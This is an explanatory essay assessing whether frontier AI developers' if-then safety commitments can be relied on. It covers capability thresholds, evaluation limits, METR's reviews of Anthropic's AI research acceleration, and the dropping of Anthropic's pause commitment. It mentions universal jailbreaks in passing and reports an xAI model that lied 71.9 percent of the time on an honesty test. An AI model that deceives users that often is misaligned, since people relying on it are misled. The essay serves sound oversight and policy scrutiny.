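# Can if-then commitments for frontier AI be relied on? Critiques and outside assessments

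## What is an if-then commitment, and what would make one reliable?

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer about what it will do if one of its models turns out to have a specified dangerous ability. The "if" is a capability threshold, for instance the ability to coach a novice through making a biological weapon. The "then" is a set of safeguards, such as tighter security around the model and controls on what users can get out of it. If the safeguards are not ready when the model reaches the threshold, the developer promises to hold back the release or stop training until they are. This last part, called the pause commitment, can be expensive to keep.

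These commitments cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies publish them in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The practice began as voluntary, with each company running the tests, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next, so outsiders can reasonably ask why they should rely on it.

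Three nonprofits do much of the outside scrutiny. METR tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and helped invent if-then commitments. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which also give it access to their models. SaferAI specialises in risk management and rates the companies' frameworks. The Future of Life Institute works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on their safety practices.

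### One commitment, step by step

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. Few people have the expertise to make a given biological or chemical weapon, and very few of those want to. A model that could advise as well as an expert would remove that protection, because anyone with access to the model could get the expertise they lacked.

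The commitment first sets a threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A model crosses it if its advice could give a malicious actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the notes, Karnofsky describes this actor as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A substantial chance is, for example, more than 10 percent.

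The next component is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model is at or near the threshold. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to build and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. A researcher could instead have volunteers attempt the hardest steps with a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or have a human expert play the part of a future model to find out where advice helps most. When Karnofsky was writing, most evaluations simply asked the model questions about biology and chemistry.

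These simple tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is very unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a model that does well may or may not be. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, with safeguards due once tests suggest that the model is close to the threshold, even without proof that it has crossed it.

The example requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It may store the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, only where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal them. The first safeguard depends on the second because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse.

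If the developer cannot meet these requirements, it should not deploy or even store such a model until it can, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which made the original public case for if-then commitments, says that a developer that cannot prevent misuse should not use the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it should protect them as well as it can and build no further models with such capabilities until its security is adequate.

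Real frameworks use looser wording than Karnofsky's example. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces their thresholds. Anthropic's threshold, in the version then in force, was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy such weapons. OpenAI's is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither definition quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful".

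### From one company's policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first RSP on 19 September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, published its proposal a week later. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The terms appear in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In it, the company would define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. In the extreme, signatories would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not bring the risk down. Four more companies signed later, making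 twenty.

The French deadline had a visible effect. Seven companies published their first framework within two weeks in February 2025, according to the dates in *Silent Revision*'s archive of every public version of these documents (Zhu, 2026). That brought the total to twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The total was still twelve when METR counted in December 2025, and Zhu counted the same twelve in September 2026.

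Six of the original sixteen signatories are on neither list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had signed and still had no published framework. Publishing a framework by a set date was about the easiest thing the companies promised in Seoul, and these six seem not to have done it.

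Not every framework contains a full if-then commitment. In METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve frameworks, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Anthropic then removed its pause commitment in February 2026.

### The case for making them

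METR argued that people who disagree about AI risk should both be able to accept an if-then commitment, because it requires burdensome measures only when tests find dangerous capabilities. Some people think AI could soon be catastrophically dangerous and would like a moratorium, while others think it is much too early to worry. Someone who expects dangerous capabilities next year will expect the safeguards next year, and someone who thinks they will never arrive will expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing.

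This is a good argument, but as METR notes, it depends on the evaluations being accurate enough. If a test result is ambiguous, the two camps can interpret it in opposite ways and continue to disagree.

A second argument is that if-then commitments help a company prepare. When a threshold has safeguards attached, a security team knows what to build and by when, which it could not learn from a general intention to be careful. A company that expects its models to reach the threshold in two years can work backwards from that date, and has a strong reason to do so because its next product may depend on it. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its RSP, reported that this had worked. To meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, the company developed increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs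 and block dangerous content. Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. These are the company's own assessments, though the order in which the policies were published is consistent with its claim of influence.

Proponents also wanted to give regulators something to copy. In 2023 nobody knew which tests to require, how often to run them, or which safeguards should go with which capability. Companies could experiment faster than legislatures, which could then put whatever worked into law. Several jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, now build on safety frameworks in their rules.

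The voluntary stage was therefore supposed to be temporary. METR said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It made this clearer a month after publication, when readers worried that it meant the opposite. Karnofsky likewise argued that where enough money is at stake, companies will sooner or later race for it, whatever they have voluntarily promised. He sketched a timeline in which standards and third-party audits would gain weight within one to two years, and policymakers could begin writing the tested practices into regulation perhaps as soon as two years out, which is about now. Critics who say that voluntary promises are not enough therefore agree with the people who designed them, and the remaining disagreement is over how useful the promises are in the meantime.

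### The escape clause

If a careful developer pauses while careless rivals continue, it falls behind, they build the dangerous model anyway, and the world may be worse off than if nobody had promised anything. METR raised this problem in its original proposal and suggested an escape clause, which lets a company relax its commitments if competitors do not match them.

METR's version of the clause lets a company continue in some scenarios, but only if it believes that the risk from other developers' progress is unacceptably high and has exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. While it continues, the company must work with governments to limit all developers, including itself. It must also tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it is using the clause and that what it is doing is no longer safe. A company would have to be fairly desperate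 to say that about its own product, so this requirement limits when the clause would be used.

The sample wording in Karnofsky's paper is much shorter. It would let a company stop adhering if some actor outside the system is close to building more capable models, and it includes no confession, though Karnofsky refers readers to METR for more detailed language. The company decides whether a rival is "close", and at the frontier one usually is, so a good deal depends on who the rivals are. Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that the situation was not imminent, because the leading models of the next generation would probably come from the few developers already interested in if-then commitments. That offered less protection than it seemed to. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of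 them citing competitors.

### Four conditions for relying on a commitment

METR wrote that adopting one of these policies should ideally be a "strong and reliable signal" that a developer will notice when going further is too dangerous, and will act on it. An outsider who reads the framework should be able to predict what the company will do. This requires four conditions, each of which addresses a criticism of the existing frameworks. The sections below compare each condition with the record.

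1. Outsiders can check the condition. The criticism here is that companies judge themselves, against wording loose enough to fit almost any result. SaferAI's study *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that thresholds often rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with nothing measurable behind them. If two honest readers can look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed the line, nobody can show that the company broke its promise. Precise wording is only half of this, since outsiders also need to see the results.

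2. Measurement arrives in time. Critics doubt that the science of evaluation is good enough, or fast enough, to carry the weight that the commitments put on it. METR conceded in 2023 that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. Speed matters as much as accuracy: a sound answer that comes after the release, or after the company has trained a stronger model, cannot trigger anything.

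3. The response is specified and feasible. A commitment can be empty because it leaves the "then" open. Google DeepMind's first framework listed possible safeguards but, as Karnofsky pointed out, did not say which of them went with which threshold. It can also be empty because it demands something the company cannot do. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company that has promised the impossible will have to pause indefinitely or change the promise, and outsiders can guess which is likelier.

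4. The company cannot cheaply drop the promise. This answers the plainest criticism, that whoever writes a voluntary policy can rewrite it. A ban on revision would be a mistake, because the field is young and some early thresholds were bound to be wrong. But revision should be visible, and weakening a commitment should cost the company something, whether with regulators, customers or its own staff. As Zhu argues, nobody can hold a developer to a standard that it can change unnoticed. SaferAI's study adds that, without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

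## Can anyone tell in time that a trigger has been reached?

A trigger can fail in three ways. The company may word it so loosely that no result could contradict the company's own reading. The wording may be clear, but the available tests may not be able to settle whether a model meets it. Or a sound test may come too late to matter. It helps to distinguish these problems because fixing one can make another worse. More thorough testing, for instance, usually takes longer.

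### Loose wording

Anthropic's main biological threshold is a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical education make and deploy a weapon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 percent of novices succeed without the model and 8 percent succeed with its help. One reader could call that a 60 percent increase and another a gap of three percentage points. The policy doesn't specify which measure to use, so Anthropic could declare the threshold reached or not reached, and no outsider could show that it was wrong.

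Companies can define thresholds more clearly than this, and in places Anthropic has. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes add that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the specialists number in the hundreds, and that the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Two honest readers would probably agree on what this threshold means, but neither could run the experiment needed to tell whether a model meets it.

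Anthropic concedes in the same document that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and accepts that developers may differ widely on what makes a good one. This probably reflects the science fairly, but it makes a broken commitment harder to prove than a fixed test score would.

### Tests that no longer settle the question

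The early biology tests were easier than the real task, so they could provide evidence of low risk only while models failed them. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing wasn't a strong argument that the risk was high, either. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity" and said its thresholds were far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected when it wrote them.

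Anthropic supported a harder test, an extensive wet-lab trial that involved real laboratory work instead of questions on a screen. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A finding that an old model gives novices substantial help very likely applies to a stronger successor too, but a finding of no help covers only the old model, which the company has since replaced. A developer needs a finding of no help to release a model without extra safeguards.

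Tests of general ability are also reaching the limit of what they can measure. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

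Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to bring out its abilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or letting it make several attempts and keeping the best. The company thought it had probably not underestimated its models substantially as a result.

### How long a safety buffer lasts

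The standard defence against late results is to act early. Anthropic's first RSP called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The company was supposed to catch a model while it was still a factor of six short of the danger level. How much time that gives depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it multiplies by *g* each year, the buffer lasts

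*t* = ln 6 / ln *g* years.

In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for ninefold growth overall. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about 9.8 months (ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years). The same footnote defines doubled progress as two years' growth in one, which in this example is 81-fold (9 × 9). The buffer then lasts about 4.9 months.

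The first RSP required Anthropic to test its models every three months. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it triples between tests six months apart, which fits inside the buffer. If it grows 81-fold a year, it increases ninefold between tests, so a model line that was just outside the buffer at one test could pass the threshold before the next. Six-month testing becomes too infrequent above 36-fold annual growth. Testing every three months would still work at 81-fold growth, with some room to spare, but a company also needs part of the buffer for running the tests and building the safeguards.

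This calculation is only an illustration, because the figures come from different versions of the policy and the ninefold growth is Anthropic's hypothetical example. But it shows that an adequate testing schedule can become useless if progress speeds up.

Anthropic had a reasonable motive for the longer interval. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities, and it did not want to rush future rounds. The delay hardly mattered, but Anthropic admitted a more serious problem in the same review. Its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and its techniques could not confidently predict how far away a threshold was. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions, which it considered low-risk while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale.

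### The AI research threshold

The threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research is especially important, because every other danger may then arrive sooner and every buffer gets shorter. Anthropic has had such a threshold for years and has reworded it repeatedly.

| RSP version | In force from | What counts as reaching the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research work, and causing "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling |
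| 3.0 | February 2026 | The ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, as opposed to doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Either models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress, observed or expected, that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation |

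Anthropic described the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the substance, but the two readings of version 3.0 were far apart. Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates the gap in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra explains that progress comes from both more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. Cotra then allows for the easy ideas running out and arrives at a labour speed-up of very roughly ten times.

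In the same model, doubling researchers' labour would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and would speed up overall progress by less than that. So for the five weeks version 3.0 was in force, a reader could not tell whether the threshold meant researchers working twice as fast or closer to ten times as fast.

Version 3.4 is clearer. Anthropic must compare the current rate of progress both with the rate it would expect and with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research. But version 3.4 sets no date by which the doubling has to arrive, and Anthropic itself decides what rate to expect. Its table of thresholds also has no entry for automating entry-level research. In February, two weeks before it replaced version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out this level was increasingly difficult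 and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It now says only that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds.

### What the outside reviews found

In its first Risk Report, also from February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The models scored too well on the task-based tests for the results to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

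In May, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey sampled only 16 people, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative, which matters more in so small a sample. METR thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up short of full automation. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The conclusion was apparently right, but nobody could have established that from the report when a decision depended on it.

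The second Risk Report followed in August. In the published version, the company said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company was less certain in the private report that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

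I think the public wording has a further problem because "not yet" describes only what had already happened, while version 3.4, in force since 8 July, also counted an expected doubling. If a company's own estimate is just under two and the models that do the work keep improving, the company would need a reason not to expect a doubling fairly soon.

METR published two documents on 5 November. The larger one, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is based on eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR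 saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

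That interval covers error in each model's score but not the choices that analysts make. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's older scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Brinsa also relays a caution that Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger. This matters for the threshold because the RSP calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained progress, not just with the period immediately before.

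Such figures can be sensitive to when the trend is assumed to have changed, as an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview shows. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports Anthropic's estimates that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the change came at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6.

Identifying the cause was less of an obstacle, because the RSP requires only that automation be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

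Readers outside the company cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR said this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". According to a Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a check on how it allocates compute that was originally in the contract. Outsiders cannot work out the answer from released models either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain.

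The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), applies the evidence to the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for doubled progress. It published this sixteen weeks after 15 July.

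Cotra went further the next day, saying that from her reading of the report and the RSP, Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold. She was giving her own opinion, and had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. Earlier that week, Anthropic had said in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

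If the threshold is met, Anthropic is committed to doing ambitious security research, comprehensively logging its AI development, systematically assessing alignment, attacking its own safeguards more strongly and getting external review of its Risk Reports, but not to pausing.

The public evidence makes it hard to tell who was right about July. An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the true figure is above or below 2, and the redacted material may or may not be more conclusive. The case for an expected doubling looks considerably stronger, and probably did in August too.

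### Acting before the answer is certain

A company can act before it has proof that a trigger has been reached. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse as a precaution, although it had not established that its model had passed the threshold. This is how Karnofsky's buffer is supposed to work, and it makes the ambiguity much less dangerous. If the model had not passed the threshold, Anthropic spent money on classifiers it did not yet need and blocked some harmless questions. The November declaration has the same merit, since Anthropic did not wait for an observed doubling that its tests might never have confirmed.

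However, a company that is unsure whether it has crossed a line will accept a modest expense much more readily than a long delay to its next model. Anthropic says that it could introduce the biology safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not be true at higher levels, where some measures might be impossible without collective action.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors, but its own uncertainty made for a weak case outside the company. One developer may add safeguards as a precaution because it cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, but a rival that interprets the same tests differently can decline to follow.

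The company also still chooses when to be cautious. Outsiders can see the precautions a developer takes, but usually not the times it looked at similar evidence and decided to carry on. If METR's suspicion about the July models is correct, Anthropic declared the threshold met almost four months after crossing it. At the doubled rate of progress, that delay would use up about four fifths of a sixfold buffer.

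## What happened when commitments became costly to keep?

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that AI companies would easily discard policies like the RSP once these became inconvenient. Gallagher summarises their economic reasoning in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Frontier training runs are enormously expensive, and the investors and compute providers who fund them will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company whose founders care mostly about safety must therefore act like a profit maximiser or lose the resources it needs to stay at the frontier.

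If they are right, good intentions should make little difference, so Anthropic is the best test. It had the strongest reputation for safety and, in Gallagher's view, the strongest commitments.

### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the main changes. The table omits changes to the testing interval and the AI research threshold.

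| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Original policy, with the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help now prompts more testing instead of stricter safeguards; a general argument that a model is far from the thresholds replaces tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; Anthropic drops its promise to define the next safety level's tests by the time it builds models at the current level |
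| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the pause commitment |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic states that it may still pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request external review and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Reworded threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
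| 3.4 | July 2026 | At least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance, see fully unredacted Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public version |

Some of these changes strengthened oversight. But versions 2.2 and 3.0, which did the most to make the policy easier to comply with, both came when a demanding requirement was taking effect or about to.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3, its stricter tier of safeguards. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees under the control of a foreign government. The revision excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats at this level did not justify defending against either group. For weapons, it worried about many people getting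 an unguarded model. In its view, a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's restrictions, was more likely to cause that than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway.

That argument is reasonable, but the change also settled an internal dispute over the standard in favour of the more convenient reading. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that some people thought Anthropic was trying to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover such people. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably meets that lower standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, where it had concentrated much of its effort.

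Version 3.0 changed far more. It removed a commitment, still present in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), to have adequate safeguards in place before training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe. It also replaced a requirement to protect model weights against state-level attackers, which would have applied at higher capability levels, with a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic says it will promote these industry recommendations but cannot commit to following them alone. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison by Williams and Freund published by the research institute GovAI, the company also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy without explaining why.

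In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must also cover internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it says are not hard commitments. It kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever competitors do. It also kept the officer responsible for the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and the annual outside check that it has followed its own procedures.

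Version 3.4 contains two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, which Anthropic intends its AI research threshold to capture. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

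### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year. By this account, the change was meant to correct a badly designed policy, and was not a response to a sudden rise in risk or a new loss of hope in regulation, which had looked unlikely for some time.

The central claim is that pausing alone would not make the world safer. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat Anthropic's pause as an opportunity, and governments would probably not treat it as a warning. There might be a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor show anyone else that they were dangerous. If it paused then, Karnofsky expects that it would look deluded and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist,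 told *TIME* more bluntly that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky also argues that the pause commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgment. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require security against state-backed hackers once that happened. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think this led the company to make unreasonable calls.

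This is probably the best argument for the change, because a severe consequence gives whoever runs the test a reason not to find that a model has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could have kept the consequence and let somebody else make that decision. Karnofsky answers that external review was still experimental, and that few organisations had both the expertise and the independence to do it.

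The last part of the defence is about motivation. Resistance to jailbreaks was difficult but achievable, and people across the company worked towards it. The next level's requirements were so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline never came. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, where someone will run faster by trying for a personal record than by trying for a world record. The Roadmap is supposed to contain difficult but achievable goals.

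### Was it a broken promise?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on Karnofsky's post that a promise its maker can rewrite at will is not a commitment. In his example, LessWrong promises never to share its users' private messages, then invokes its right to change the privacy policy and shares them a week later. Users would not accept the changed policy as proof that LessWrong had kept its word.

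Karnofsky replies that a change which took a year of hard work was hardly "at will". The change did take effort, but everything that slowed it down was inside Anthropic. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the responsible officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No regulator or customer has to agree, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

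Habryka also says that people took the old policy as binding. He writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. He cites a public exchange with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Hubinger replies that he was describing the conditions for a pause in the policy as it then stood, which he says were clear, and was not ruling out later changes. Hubinger adds that he always said the approach depended on companies' policies turning into regulation.

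Habryka says Anthropic employees told him that the company would protect its weights against state-backed hackers or pause, and dismissed his view that such security was out of reach. According to him, other people relied on these assurances when they argued for beating China to powerful AI, assuming that China could not simply steal it. This is mostly one person's memory of private conversations, so it is hard to know how many people relied on the promise or what they would otherwise have done. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

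Anthropic's defenders can point out that the RSP always had an escape clause. Under the very narrow clause in version 1.0, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that imminent global catastrophe was likely. Version 2.0 let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

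The clause shows that the promise to pause was conditional, but Anthropic never said that the condition had been met. Even in version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It relied instead on its general power to amend the policy. The clause therefore contradicts the view that Anthropic had promised to pause whatever its rivals did, but not Habryka's claim that employees described the promise as much firmer than it was.

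Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed its escape clause, but preferred to change it earlier and on principle. He thought a last-minute exit would teach other developers that they can scrap a commitment once it is inconvenient enough, and nobody will react. The drawback is that changing the policy early also let Anthropic avoid the admission of danger that METR had wanted any use of an escape clause to require.

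Williams and Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, but a Risk Report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk and justifies deployment anyway will not have the same effect. However, they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports and Roadmap, although Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

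They argue that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. This seems right. Anthropic had good reason to withdraw its promise to stop state-backed hackers, since that is impossible, but this doesn't explain why it didn't make easier promises.

### Disputed cases at OpenAI, xAI and Google

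Anthropic changed its rules publicly. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety policies, accuses three other developers of not following rules that were still in force. Gallagher describes the cases and the companies' replies.

The clearest case concerns xAI. In August 2025 it published a framework in which it committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. If xAI wanted to exempt coding models, it could have said so in the framework it had just published. Gallagher adds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous as a coding agent, because coding agents act with less supervision than chatbots. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time, just within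 the limit.

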